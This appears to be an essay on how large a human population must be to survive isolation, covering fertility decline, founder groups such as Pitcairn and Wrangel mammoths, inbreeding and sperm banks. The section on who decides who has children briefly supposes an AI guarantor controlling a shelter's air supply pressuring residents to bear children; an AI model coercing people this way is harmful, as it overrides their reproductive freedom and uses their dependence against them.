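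The threshold of 2.7 seems to come from requiring people to find partners within their own family. If a woman's daughters can have children only when she also has at least one son, and b is the average number of children per woman, then the average number of daughters who can go on to have children is (b/2)(1 − e^(−b/2)). This reaches 1 when b is 2.7. If people find partners outside their own family and every child survives, more than two children per woman is enough for growth on average.

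A founding group's risk of dying out through bad luck also falls quickly as its numbers grow. Suppose each of 100 founding women has an independent 6% chance of starting a lineage that lasts. The chance that all 100 lineages die out is then 0.94^100, or about 0.2%. This estimate is rough, since the 6% comes from six successes in 100 runs and the calculation assumes unlimited room, but it shows that a community is much less likely to die out than a single family. Cuaresma and colleagues say that extinction is not an immediate issue for developed countries, because their populations are so large.

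In *How big does a population need to be ...?*, Bryant, Kukutai and Zhang (2024) ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of population size, birth rate and death rate, using rates typical of pre-industrial societies. Chance births and deaths strongly affected the mix of ages and sexes in populations of about 100, but had much less effect at 1,000 and almost none at 10,000. The study measured age structure rather than extinction, but its results suggest that each of the ten separate communities could largely ignore this kind of luck, while the shelter, with 500 people, would have to watch for it.

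### Why a floor on numbers is not enough

Chance is a danger to small populations, but a population of any size will eventually die out if its average fertility stays below replacement. About two-thirds of people now live in places with fertility below 2.1 births per woman. Cuaresma and colleagues list rates of 1.66 in the United States, 1.30 in Japan and 0.87 in South Korea, and cite a projection that Japan's population will fall by 31% each generation if fertility stays this low.

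| Population | At the start | After 150 years | After 300 years | After 600 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single city | 1,000,000 | 156,000 | 24,500 | 600 |
| Ten communities together | 100,000 | 15,600 | 2,450 | 60 |
| Shelter | 500 | 78 | 12 | 0 |

*The three imagined populations if each 30-year generation is 31% smaller than the last (rounded).*

At this rate a population ten times as large lasts only about 190 years longer. A promise that the city would never have fewer than 10,000 people would fail after about 370 years, even without a disaster. Moving people between the ten communities would not help, because all ten would be shrinking.

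The table assumes that people will behave the same way for 600 years, so it is not a forecast. Demographers have become wary of drawing conclusions from a single fertility threshold. They coined the term "lowest-low fertility" for rates of 1.3 or below, which in 2000 affected about 344 million people, mostly in Eastern and Southern Europe, according to the Population Council. Gietel-Basten and Pardo, in *The end of lowest-low as we knew it*, argue that the label no longer explains much, because such rates are now so widespread and the countries that have them are changing in such different ways. The decline could also reverse if some groups go on having larger families and their children do the same, since those groups would make up a growing share of the population.

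That hope is reasonable for eight billion people but not for 500, who would have few such groups and little time. A country can also make up for missing births through immigration, but neither a closed shelter nor humanity as a whole can.

A guarantor that waits until the population nears the minimum will probably act too late. After decades of low fertility, a population has many old people and few young women, so it keeps shrinking for a while even if births per woman return to replacement level. A guarantee therefore needs a target for births as well as for population size, and the guarantor has to act on the births target while the population is still large.

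### Who decides who has children

One objection to a target for births is that the models reach their small numbers partly by controlling people's most private decisions. HERITAGE assigns each woman a random man for each child rather than a lasting partner, which is one reason its minimum is lower than Moore's. It lets people have children only within a set range of ages and stops all new pregnancies when the ship is full. The only exception to this control is that women who are already pregnant may give birth, which Marin and Beluffi allow to avoid imposed abortions.

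Marin asked who would set and enforce such rules. He thought a vote by the whole crew might lead to delay and incompatible proposals, and that a hierarchy could turn into something like military rule. Moore doubted that planners could control later generations at all. According to Spaceflight Now, he said people on Earth could do little to stop a crew from setting up a system of slavery on the way.

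Hein and colleagues reply that reproduction rules need not be a problem, because people who choose to live on such a ship would make rules to keep their numbers within its capacity, much as every society already regulates behaviour. This argument is fair for the founders but weaker for their descendants, who never chose the ship. Moore answered that parents always make choices that shape their children's lives, such as moving to another city or country. However, the children of emigrants can usually move again when they grow up.

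The reply also deals mainly with rules that limit births. A guarantee with a minimum population creates the opposite pressure, to make people have children they don't want. Turyshev rejects compulsory reproduction and says planners should not treat "reproductive targets as instructions to residents". He warns that an organisation in control of air, water, jobs and health records could use residents' dependence to coerce them. He therefore wants protected basic services, independent medical oversight, and a way for residents to take part in decisions and settle disputes. An AI system that controlled the shelter's air supply and had promised a minimum population would likewise have the means and a reason to pressure residents into having children.

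A larger founding population removes much of the need to control who has children with whom. Marin set no limit on inbreeding in his 200-year simulations. About 20% of the smaller crew had related parents, but in the crew of 14,000 the share stayed below 0.22%. A community of thousands could let people choose their own partners, subject only to the usual incest taboos. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could allow a smaller group the same freedom by adding unrelated parents. Neither measure helps if people don't want children, and the crew of 14,000 died out despite having very little inbreeding.

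The main voluntary way to address that problem is to offer incentives, such as money, housing, childcare and time off work. Cuaresma and colleagues note that fertility in Europe and some developed Asian countries has stayed below replacement since the 1980s, despite policies to encourage births. Some of those policies may have slowed the decline, and a guarantor with far more to offer might do better. But nobody has shown that incentives can bring a population from 1.3 children per woman back to 2.1 and keep it there.

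A larger starting population gives voluntary measures more time to work. At Japan's projected rate of decline, the city would take about 370 years to fall to 10,000 people, long enough to try many policies and drop the ones that fail. The shelter would fall to about 240 people in 60 years, and its guarantor would soon have to choose between breaking the promise and forcing people to have children. A guarantor should make that choice before promising a population floor. If residents' freedom comes first, as Turyshev's position implies, the guarantor can promise room, medical care and help with raising children, but not a minimum population.

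## What small populations of the past show

The results for simulated crews depend on assumptions about births, deaths and disasters, which we can check against small populations that really existed. Written records cover only a few of these populations, all recent. For the rest, geneticists work from the DNA of descendants or old bones, which usually gives them an effective population size rather than a headcount.

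### The claimed crash to 1,280

The most dramatic case would be the ancestors of everyone alive today. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. According to The New York Times (2023), the researchers estimated the loss at 98.7%, which implies about 98,000 breeding individuals beforehand. If the ratio of effective to total population was the same as on the island of 120 people, 1,280 breeding individuals would mean nearly 6,000 people alive at once. A population smaller than one of the ten separate communities would then have lasted almost 5,000 generations.

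Hu and colleagues started from the genomes of 3,154 living people. At each place where people's DNA differs, they counted how many of the sampled copies carry the newer variant. They then tallied how many variants appear in one copy, how many in two, and so on. Geneticists call this tally the site frequency spectrum, and its shape depends on past population size. Any two copies of a gene descend from a single ancestral copy, which usually existed more recently if the population was small, so a long crash changes how many variants are rare and how many are common. A program called FitCoal calculates the tally that each possible history would produce and selects the history whose tally best matches the real one.

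Very different histories can produce almost the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a smooth history with a mild decline and no crash, and its tally closely matched that of the claimed bottleneck. They then tested three programs on data from this smooth history. Two roughly recovered the mild decline, but the third, FitCoal, reported a sharp crash. They also noted that Hu and colleagues had found the crash only in African populations. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 800,000 years earlier should show up in everyone. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a history without the bottleneck fits the data better.

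FitCoal's developers answered in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They compared FitCoal and mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their smooth history, against an average of ten billion simulations. FitCoal's calculated tally matched the average in 194 of 215 categories and mushi's was much further off, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). FitCoal also recovered a crash from simulated data that contained one, while mushi missed it, but Deng and colleagues' complaint was that FitCoal reports false crashes. The team now sees no significant difference between the bottlenecks it infers for Africans and non-Africans, which would remove one objection if it holds up.

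The critics' case seems stronger. *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins* (Gutenkunst, 2026) describes further simulations in which FitCoal did well overall but could still produce false ancient bottlenecks. It also describes a separate analysis that combined three kinds of genetic evidence and found little support for a dramatic crash. FitCoal also assumes that all human ancestors belonged to one freely mixing population, which the evidence increasingly contradicts.

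Cousins, Scally and Durbin dropped that assumption in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (2025). In their best-fitting history, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing about 80% of modern ancestry and the other 20%. The population that contributed 80% went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, and the researchers could not get a comparable fit without it. But the other population had an effective size of about 39,000, so a bottleneck in our main line of ancestry need not mean that only a few thousand humans were alive.

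The fossil evidence for the proposed crash is inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues point to a gap in the African record at about the time of the crash. But Chris Stringer, quoted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, finds it surprising that a severe global climate shift did not leave more of a gap elsewhere.

Other estimates of ancestral effective size are much higher:

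- A study of mobile pieces of DNA gave about 18,500 a million years ago, or at most 55,500 people in total, according to Scientific American's *Endangered Species*.
- *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* fitted a drop from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago.
- *Robust Demographic Inference from Genomic and SNP Data* gives an ancestral size of 12,000 to 13,000.
- *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* gives up to about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago.

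Even 1,280 is above the long-term effective size of 1,000 that Frankham and colleagues proposed, so the crash, if it was real, is no reason to lower that threshold.

### Founding new lands

About 50,000 years ago or earlier, people crossed the sea to Sahul, the continent that Australia and New Guinea formed when sea levels were lower. In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (2019), Corey Bradshaw and his colleagues estimated how many settlers the population needed to survive. They simulated groups of different sizes, using birth and death rates from hunter-gatherer societies and an estimate of how many people the land could feed. In their simulations, 1,300 to 1,550 people had to arrive to keep the risk of extinction or near-extinction at about 10% or less. They could have come together, or in groups of at least 130 spread over 700 to 900 years.

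This figure is the number of people who would have been needed for reasonably good odds of survival, though people often repeat it as the number who came. It comes from a population viability analysis of a past event, so it can't independently test such analyses. If only 300 people landed, they may have been lucky.

The genetic evidence doesn't help much here. *Human paternal and maternal demographic histories* estimates the ancestral effective number of women in Oceania at 52, with a range of 4 to 112. But it gives only 57 for Africa, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates above. In the study's own tests, the method was much less reliable for ancestral sizes than for current ones. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* infers a severe bottleneck and slow growth in the ancestors of Papua New Guineans. *The Episode of Genetic Drift Defining the Migration of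 Humans* suggests instead, on thin evidence, that the group that reached Australia was large enough to resist drift.

Jody Hey's *On the Number of New World Founders* (2005) estimated that the founding population of the Americas had an effective size of fewer than 80, while Fagundes and colleagues (2018) later put it at about 250. The founders' descendants numbered in the tens of millions by 1492. Their long and successful isolation did not prepare them for contact with Europeans, and epidemics from Europe, together with war and enslavement, killed most of them.

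Polynesians settled New Zealand about 700 years ago. Two studies have estimated the number of founding women from mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Murray-McIntosh and colleagues (1998) estimated 50 to 100, and Whyte and colleagues (2005) estimated 170 to 230. When Captain Cook arrived in 1769, there were probably about 100,000 Māori.

All of these settlers had room to grow, which the people in the shelter lack. Genetic drift does most of its damage while a population is small, so a group that doubles every generation is soon large enough to avoid most of it, but a crew that must stay below 500 remains exposed as long as it stays that small.

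### Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha

Written records show what happened to groups of a few dozen people on two remote islands. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* hid on Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, with 18 or so Polynesians. By 1800, 14 of the 15 men were dead, most of them murdered. The women and their children kept the settlement going, and it grew from about 35 people in 1808 to about 190 in 1856, or roughly 3.6% a year. By then the islanders had outgrown Pitcairn, and all of them moved to Norfolk Island, though a few families later returned. The anthropologist Harry Shapiro, who studied the descendants in the 1920s and 1930s, found them tall and generally healthy. No more than about 50 people live on Pitcairn now, mainly because the young emigrate.

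Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has about 240 inhabitants, who descend mostly from some 15 settlers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Having so few founders has affected the islanders' health. In the 1960s four of them, about 1 in 60, had retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys sight and affects roughly 1 in 4,000 people elsewhere. In the 1990s about half the islanders showed signs of asthma, which several of the founders had probably carried. Neither disease stopped the population from growing, though both harmed the islanders and inbreeding depression may have harmed them in other ways.

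The threats to Tristan's survival were emigration, an accident at sea and a volcanic eruption. Emigration cut the population from 103 to 33 in the 1850s. In 1885, 15 men drowned when they rowed out together to trade with a passing ship, and so many of the bereaved families left that the population fell from 106 to 59 within a few years. In 1961 a volcano erupted beside the village, and British authorities evacuated everyone to England. Most returned two years later.

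The eruption would have wiped out a population in a sealed shelter. Pitcairn also had outside help, including three British men who joined the community in the 1820s. So neither island had the kind of closed population that HERITAGE simulates. Their histories suggest that Marin and Beluffi were right that a small group can multiply, but that their simulation left out many of the things most likely to destroy it, such as murder and the loss of a crowded boat.

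| Group | Estimated founders | Source of the estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 1,300 to 1,550 people | Simulation of how many were needed | Lasted to the present |
| The Americas | Under 80, or about 250 (effective size) | DNA | Tens of millions by 1492 |
| New Zealand | 50 to 100, or 170 to 230 women | Mitochondrial DNA | About 100,000 by 1769 |
| Pitcairn | About 27 people | Documents | About 190 by 1856, then emigration |
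| Tristan da Cunha | About 15 people | Documents and DNA | About 240 today |

*Founding groups. The estimates measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable.*

### The mammoths of Wrangel Island

The woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, are the best-studied example of a population that nobody could join or rescue. Rising seas cut them off about 10,000 years ago, and they outlived the mainland mammoths by thousands of years. In *Temporal dynamics of woolly mammoth genome erosion prior to extinction* (2024), Dehasque and colleagues compared 14 genomes from the island with seven from older mainland mammoths. They concluded that at most eight animals founded the island population. It grew to between 200 and 300 within about 20 generations, then remained stable for 6,000 years before dying out about 4,000 years ago.

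Even if every one of those animals had bred, the effective size would have been well below Franklin's long-term threshold of 500. The expected genetic damage did occur, but slowly. Mildly harmful variants built up over hundreds of generations, while selection removed the most harmful ones because animals that carried them tended to die young or leave few offspring. Rogers and Slatkin (2017) had already found many damaged genes in one late Wrangel mammoth and suggested that the species suffered a genomic meltdown.

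If genetic decline alone had killed the mammoths, their numbers should have dwindled as the damage built up. Dehasque and colleagues found no decline in numbers, which makes a sudden cause, such as disease or a run of terrible weather, more likely. But their latest samples date from about 300 years before the extinction, so they could have missed a late decline. A population weakened by genetic damage might also have died in an epidemic that a healthier one would have survived.

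A burrowing rodent from Patagonia has also endured, lasting at least 2,000 years with very little genetic variation after its population collapsed. *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* (Chan, Anderson and Hadly, 2006) estimates that its effective number of females fell from about 95,000 to fewer than 300 nearly 3,000 years ago.

If the Wrangel mammoths' 6,000 years were the average lifetime of a population with a constant risk of extinction, that population would have about an 85% chance of surviving any given 1,000 years, compared with the 99% in Shaffer's standard. One extinction is a poor basis for estimating that risk, and the Wrangel mammoths are famous because they lasted longest. Those on St Paul Island, off Alaska, disappeared about 5,600 years ago, apparently because fresh water ran short.

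### The groups that left no record

The same problem affects the human cases. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk from the cases that survived it, because the others are no longer visible. Suppose 100 groups of settlers set out and ten last for 500 years. If archaeologists find traces of all ten survivors but only ten of the 90 failures, the chance of survival will look like one in two when it was one in ten.

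When the Bounty mutineers landed on Pitcairn, the island was empty, but they found stone platforms and carved figures from an earlier Polynesian settlement. Archaeologists think that those settlers, and others on nearby Henderson Island, depended on trade with Mangareva, hundreds of kilometres away, and that both settlements ended after the voyages stopped. One settlement on Pitcairn has lasted and one has failed, so the mutineers' success does not show that 27 people are enough to survive there. Europeans found about two dozen other Pacific islands uninhabited but with remains of earlier settlement. The Norse in Greenland probably numbered 2,000 or more at their peak and traded with Europe, but they were gone after about 450 years.

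Ancient DNA also reveals lost groups. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* describes a small population that lived in what are now Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago and shows no genetic continuity with later Europeans. The two best-preserved genomes are about as heterozygous as those of other people outside Africa, so the group seems to have disappeared without first losing most of its long-term diversity. *Assessing the Relationship of Ancient and Modern Populations* found signs of extremely small effective population sizes in a range of ancient groups from western Eurasia and concluded that none of them contributed a large proportion of the ancestry of a modern sample with European roots.

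Groups that did last often had neighbours. *Ancient DNA and deep population structure in sub-Saharan African foragers* estimates effective sizes from 377 to 5,470 for ancient individuals, and cites about 500 to 1,500 for many forager groups today. These figures do not show that 500 people can survive alone, because such groups can find partners and refuge among their neighbours. The strongest human example of long isolation is probably Tasmania, where a few thousand people lived for some 10,000 years without outside contact, though archaeologists dispute whether they lost skills during that time. The Tasmanians lived in many bands spread over a large island, so they resemble the ten communities far more than the shelter.

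Survivorship bias is strongest for the species as a whole. If our ancestors had died out 900,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study the crash, so we can infer little from their survival about how likely it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued that this bias is unlikely to change their bounds on natural extinction much. They noted that the bounds agree with extinction rates for other mammals, which researchers can observe whether or not those species survived. Their argument applies to a widespread species, so it does not cover a few thousand survivors in one place.

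Even a complete record could not support a guarantee. To be 95% confident that a certain kind of group has at least a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, researchers would have to follow about 300 such groups for that long and see none fail. Perhaps a dozen isolated populations are well documented, and hardly any of them have been isolated for 1,000 years.

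## Genetic diversity

A group whose members are too alike genetically can suffer even if it avoids famine, murder and shipwreck. Within a few generations it may face inbreeding depression, which is reduced health and fertility in the children of related parents. Later it may be unable to adapt to a new disease or a changed environment because it has lost the gene variants that would have helped.

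### Two measures of variety

One measure of genetic diversity is heterozygosity, the chance that two gene copies drawn at random from a population differ. Another is the number of distinct variants. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, explain how the two measures differ with three imagined populations of captive birds that are about to return to the wild. One gene affects how far the birds can fly. Population A has two equally common variants of it, worth 1 and 1.1 units of endurance. Population B has the same two and a rare third, worth 1.2. Nearly all the copies in population C are worth 1, but 1% are worth 1.2. A and B improve faster at first because they have high heterozygosity. But A can never get past 1.1, while B and C can reach 1.2 if chance doesn't remove the rare variant first. Hoban, Forester and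 colleagues (2026), in *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation*, describe this as the difference between adapting "quickly" and adapting "well".

Even a few founders keep most of a population's heterozygosity. Everyone has two copies of most genes, so N randomly chosen founders carry 2N copies and keep, on average, 1 − 1/(2N) of the original heterozygosity. Two people keep 75%, ten keep 95% and 50 keep 99%. Genetic drift then removes a little more each generation. After t generations at an effective population size of Ne, the remaining share of the founders' heterozygosity is (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t, ignoring new mutations. Over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, an effective size of 50 keeps about 67% and one of 500 about 96%.

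Rare variants disappear much more easily than heterozygosity does. If a variant makes up a fraction p of all gene copies, the chance that N random founders all lack it is (1 − p)^(2N). Fifty founders keep 99% of heterozygosity, but the chance that they all lack a variant at 1% frequency is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a variant at 0.1%, the chance is about 90% with 50 founders and about 37% with 500.

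The MHC, a family of genes that people and penguins both have, helps the immune system recognise infections, and some of these genes have many variants. Researchers found 45 variants of one MHC gene in just 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins. Two of those birds would keep 75% of the heterozygosity but at most four of the 45 variants. Allendorf and colleagues also cite a study of tropical trees in which smaller, more isolated populations had fewer variants of their resistance genes and weaker defences against disease.

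Effective size alone does not determine how many genetic variants a population loses. In one experiment, researchers put fruit flies through either a short, severe crash or a long, mild one, each designed to give an effective size of 100 over 57 generations. Both groups lost similar amounts of heterozygosity, but the severe crash removed more variants. A guarantee that specified only an average effective size could therefore allow a short crash that caused a lasting loss of variants. Hoban and colleagues, who helped develop the international indicator based on an effective size of 500, accept this criticism. They recommend also tracking falls in census size and keeping as many genetically distinct populations as possible.

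Mutation can recreate a lost variant, but very slowly in a small group. Each generation, a given letter of human DNA mutates in roughly one of every 100 million copies. At that rate, the letter would mutate about once every 50 generations in the single city of one million people, and about once every 100,000 generations in the shelter of 500.

### Inbreeding without marrying relatives

Many harmful variants are recessive, so they do little damage unless a person inherits two copies. According to *Human Knockout Carriers*, the average person carries one or two variants that would be lethal in two copies, or a larger number of weaker ones that add up to the same risk. First cousins may both have inherited the same variant from a shared grandparent. By this estimate, their child has about a 3 to 6% chance of dying from inheriting two copies of a harmful variant, on top of the ordinary risks.

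In *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes* (2019), Clark, Okada and colleagues measured the wider effects of inbreeding in 1.4 million people. They looked for long stretches of DNA in which a person's two copies were identical, a sign that the parents shared ancestors. People as inbred as the children of first cousins had 0.10 fewer children on average than people with unrelated parents, and their odds of having any children were 35% lower. (The paper's abstract gives a 55% decrease, which seems to be the increase in the odds of being childless.) More inbred people also tended to be shorter and to have a weaker grip and poorer overall health.

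Family background might explain some of this, because cousin marriage is more common in some communities than others. So Clark and colleagues compared full siblings, who grow up in the same family but differ by chance in how much of the DNA they inherit from one parent is identical to the DNA they inherit from the other. The effects among siblings were about four-fifths as large, which suggests that most of the harm is genetic.

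A closed population becomes inbred even if no one marries a known relative, because eventually everyone is related. This is common among the Amish and the Hutterites, two religious communities in North America. If mating is random, the average inbreeding coefficient equals the share of heterozygosity lost since the founding. In the shelter, with an effective size of about 110, it would reach the level of first cousins' children after about 14 generations, or 350 years. After 40 generations it would be about 17%, higher than the 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece.

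It's hard to say how much harm this inbreeding would do. If each founder carried one or two lethal recessives and selection removed none of them, about 8 to 15% of children would die from inheriting two copies of one by the fortieth generation. If inbreeding harmed people at the rate that Frankham and colleagues use for wild animals, survival and reproduction together would fall by about 63%. The human figure leaves out lost fertility and the animal figure doesn't account for medical care, so the real loss would probably lie between them. Inbreeding can also wipe out populations. In a wildflower experiment cited by Frankham and colleagues, raising the inbreeding coefficient by five percentage points increased the share of populations that died out from 25% to 69%.

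### Why purging is not a safe plan

Inbreeding also exposes harmful recessive alleles to natural selection, which makes them rarer. This process, called purging, offers some hope for the shelter. *Genetic purging in captive endangered ungulates with extremely low effective population sizes* notes that purging can substantially reduce inbreeding depression. Purging tends to work better when inbreeding builds up slowly, though it may then take many generations.

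But purging is least effective in small populations, which need it most. It can remove only highly recessive mutations there, according to *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals*, because chance overwhelms weak selection. *Dynamics of Deleterious Mutations and Purifying Selection in Small Population Isolates* compared wild populations with very different levels of inbreeding and found that even highly inbred populations usually purged strongly harmful variants. Mildly harmful variants, however, built up faster than selection could remove them, as they did in the mammoths of Wrangel Island.

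Even lethal variants can persist. *Loss of function mutations in essential genes cause embryonic lethality in pigs* studied two commercial pig populations with effective sizes of 100 to 150, about the same as the shelter's. It estimated that each population still carried about 20 recessive lethal variants, which killed about 1% of embryos.

Purging also works only through early deaths and childlessness, so a guarantor should not plan on it. A species that produces hundreds of young can absorb those losses, but people have few children. If 8 to 15% of the shelter's children died from inbreeding, women would need to average about 2.3 to 2.5 births instead of 2.1 to keep the population stable.

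Newcomers can help, but they also bring harmful variants. The wolves of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, nearly died out soon after a single wolf arrived from the large mainland population. Kyriazis, Wayne and Lohmueller (2020), in *Strongly deleterious mutations are a primary determinant of extinction risk*, use the case to question the usual advice to maximise diversity by bringing in animals from large populations. Large populations can carry many strongly harmful recessive variants with little visible effect, but these become dangerous when a newcomer's descendants breed with each other. For people, this seems a reason to bring in many unrelated newcomers rather than one or two.

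### How the three populations compare

| Population | Heterozygosity left after 40 generations | Generations until the average person is as inbred as a child of first cousins | Chance that a variant at 1% disappears within 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 83% | 14 | About 90% |
| One of the ten communities, isolated | 99% | 280 | About 11% |
| Single city | 99.99% | 28,000 | Almost zero |

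*Estimates for effective sizes of 110, 2,200 and 220,000, ignoring mutation and selection. The last column uses a standard approximation for rare variants, e^(−4·Ne·p/t).*

The shelter keeps most of its heterozygosity for 1,000 years but loses most of its rare variants. Still, at the breakdown rate used earlier, there is about a 30% chance that its machinery would fail permanently before the average resident was as inbred as a child of first cousins.

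The ten communities would do well even if they never exchanged members. Each would lose different variants by chance, so all ten would rarely lose the same one. The city has no inbreeding problem, but reducing eight billion people to one million would remove many very rare variants. If one gene copy in 10 million carries a variant, about 1,600 copies of it exist today, and a random million people would have an 82% chance of carrying none of them. Many such variants are useless or harmful, so losing them probably matters little in the short run.

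### What people from one region carry

These figures assume founders drawn at random from all of humanity, but a real refuge might take everyone from the surrounding region. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared the average diversity within single populations with the diversity of the whole species, which gives an estimate of how much such a refuge would preserve. He found that about 85.4% of the variation was within populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same conventional race, and 6.3% was between races. Novembre (2022), in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, reports that later studies with other kinds of genetic data put the share within populations at 89%, or even 93 to 95%.

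A refuge that took all its founders from one population would therefore keep roughly 85 to 95% of human heterozygosity. The missing 5 to 15% is as much as the shelter would lose through drift in about 11 to 35 generations.

Lewontin's best-known critic, A. W. F. Edwards, pointed out in 2003 that small differences across many genes can together show which population a person comes from. Novembre argues that this does not contradict Lewontin, who was asking how much populations differ at a typical gene. Skin colour is an exception, with an estimated 91% of its variation lying between populations. People in a refuge drawn from one region could therefore look very similar and still carry most of the variation in other traits.

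Biddanda, Rice and Novembre (2020) found in *A variant-centric perspective on geographic patterns of human allele frequency variation* that most human genetic variants are rare and confined to one area, while variants common in one region are more likely to be shared worldwide than to be unique to it. A refuge populated from one region would therefore keep most common variants but lose many rare ones from elsewhere.

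Some of the lost variants would be common ones. *Worldwide genetic variation of the IGHV and TRBV immune receptor gene families* found 19 single-letter variants that occurred in only one region. Most had a frequency above 10% there, and one reached 42%. Fifteen of the 19 occurred only in Africa, so a refuge without African founders would lose the most. Almarri, Bergström and colleagues (2020), in *Population Structure, Stratification, and Introgression of Human Structural Variation*, likewise found larger DNA changes that are common on one continent, or even in one population, and absent elsewhere. These studies don't show that people without the variants are more likely to die of disease, but losing variation in immune genes still seems unwise.

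Where the founders come from can matter more than how many there are. If all one million people in the city came from one region, they would lack the genetic variants found only in other regions. Ten communities of 10,000, each founded from a different part of the world, could preserve many of those variants with a tenth as many people.

### Freezers, files and gene editing

A small group might make up for its size by storing the genes of people outside it. Allendorf and colleagues describe a population of 500 pines in which loggers cut down every tree except one, which holds 5,000 seeds fertilised by pollen from the whole forest. Together, the seeds have about 12.5% less heterozygosity than the original population but keep almost all of its genetic variants. Frozen sperm could do something similar for people, though more slowly, because each woman has only a few children.

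The shelter would need few donors. If a share m of each generation's gene copies comes from outside, the average inbreeding coefficient levels off at about 1/(1 + 4·Ne·m). At an effective size of 110, an m of about 3.4% would keep average inbreeding at or below that of first cousins' children. A donor supplies half of a child's genes, so about one child in 15, or about 12 in each generation, would need a donor father. For 1,000 years, 480 unrelated donors would be enough.

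Keeping rare variants would take a much larger bank of frozen samples. *Minimising Risks of Reduced Genetic Diversity in Marine Restoration* reports a similar problem in simulations of restoring kelp, a large seaweed, where a modest number of donors preserved heterozygosity but keeping rare variants took far more. The shelter could also use only a few samples in each generation, so most rare variants would stay in the freezer, where they could not protect anyone from a sudden epidemic.

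Sperm is the simplest human material to use. The residents would need a reliable supply of liquid nitrogen, someone who could thaw and test the samples, and women who wanted donor-conceived children. Frozen eggs and embryos also need a fertility laboratory, trained staff and hormone drugs. An embryo can bring in a complete set of outside genes, but a woman still has to carry it. Women have given birth to children from embryos frozen about 30 years earlier, but that is only 3% of the 1,000 years the guarantee would have to cover. The freezer also depends on the shelter's power supply, so the same failure that left the residents most in need of the bank could destroy it.

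Genomes are much easier to keep as computer files, which don't need freezing and can be copied to many places. But to produce a child from a file, someone would have to make the DNA and put it into a living cell that could develop normally, and laboratories have so far built complete genomes only for viruses and microbes. For now, a genome library is useful mainly as a record of the genetic diversity a population has lost.

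Gene editing might eventually restore some of those variants. The Tech Interactive's *What is the minimum number of individuals it would take to maintain* (2005), a popular science page, says about 160 founders are needed and suggests that genetic engineering could halve that number. It gives no calculation for the halving, and a later editor's note calls the relevance of the 160 figure debatable.

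The main obstacle to gene editing is not knowing what to edit. Clark and colleagues conclude that inbreeding depression comes mostly from rare recessive variants, and most of these are still unidentified. Making precise changes is also difficult. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to imitate a natural variant that protects against HIV, but his changes did not match it. Editing could correct a few well-understood diseases if the shelter had a fertility clinic, a sequencing laboratory and experts to run them. A sperm sample needs less equipment and supplies thousands of variants in combinations that have already worked in a living person.

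Frozen sperm could therefore replace much of the genetic diversity carried by living people, for as long as the freezer and a basic clinic kept working. Genetic data files and gene editing can't yet do this. The ten communities need none of this equipment, because their members already carry the variants and can have children without it.

### Choosing the founders

A diversity clause could lead a guarantor to sort people by ancestry or reject those with unwanted genes. A guarantor that tried to maximise a genetic score, for example, might bring back racial quotas to make survival safer. The history of race science makes this a serious worry. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* describes research showing that people used the modern concept of race from the start to justify colonialism, slavery and genocide.

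A large enough random sample would make ancestry quotas unnecessary. If a variant has a frequency of 20% in a region with 2% of the world's people and occurs nowhere else, its worldwide frequency is 0.4%. A lottery for 500 places would miss it only about 2% of the time. A lottery for 50 places would miss it about 67% of the time, and the obvious remedy is to take more people.

A real lottery would not be perfectly random, because some people would refuse to go, others would never hear about it, and the refuge would need some doctors and engineers. The organisers could correct for much of this by drawing names from many places around the world. They would need to know where people live, but not their race or DNA. A guarantee could specify this procedure instead of a target for heterozygosity. This would give the guarantor less reason to rank people by their genes.

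There is even less reason to select people by health. If lethal recessives are distributed at random, with an average of one or two per person, between 63% and 86% of people carry at least one. Excluding every carrier would reject most healthy people, along with all their other genetic variants.

Couples can deal with many known recessive diseases later, when they plan to have children. The Hutterites descend from about 90 founders, and some inherited diseases are unusually common among them. *Development of a diagnostic DNA chip* describes a test that can screen them for 32 disease-causing mutations. If both partners carry the same mutation, each child has a one in four chance of having the disease, and the couple can decide what to do. The test misses harmful variants that nobody has identified, but it doesn't exclude anyone from the community.

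## Cultural diversity and the survival of knowledge

Unlike genes, skills such as boatbuilding and surgery last only if each generation learns them again. A population could therefore keep nearly all its genetic diversity and still lose the knowledge it needs to feed itself.

One reason for a guarantee to require cultural diversity is that different practices fail in different conditions, so a disaster that ruins one way of life may spare another. The Norse farmers in Greenland died out or left, but the Inuit, who hunted seals from kayaks and through the ice, lived through the same cold centuries. If everyone in Greenland had lived as the Norse did, there might have been nobody left there.

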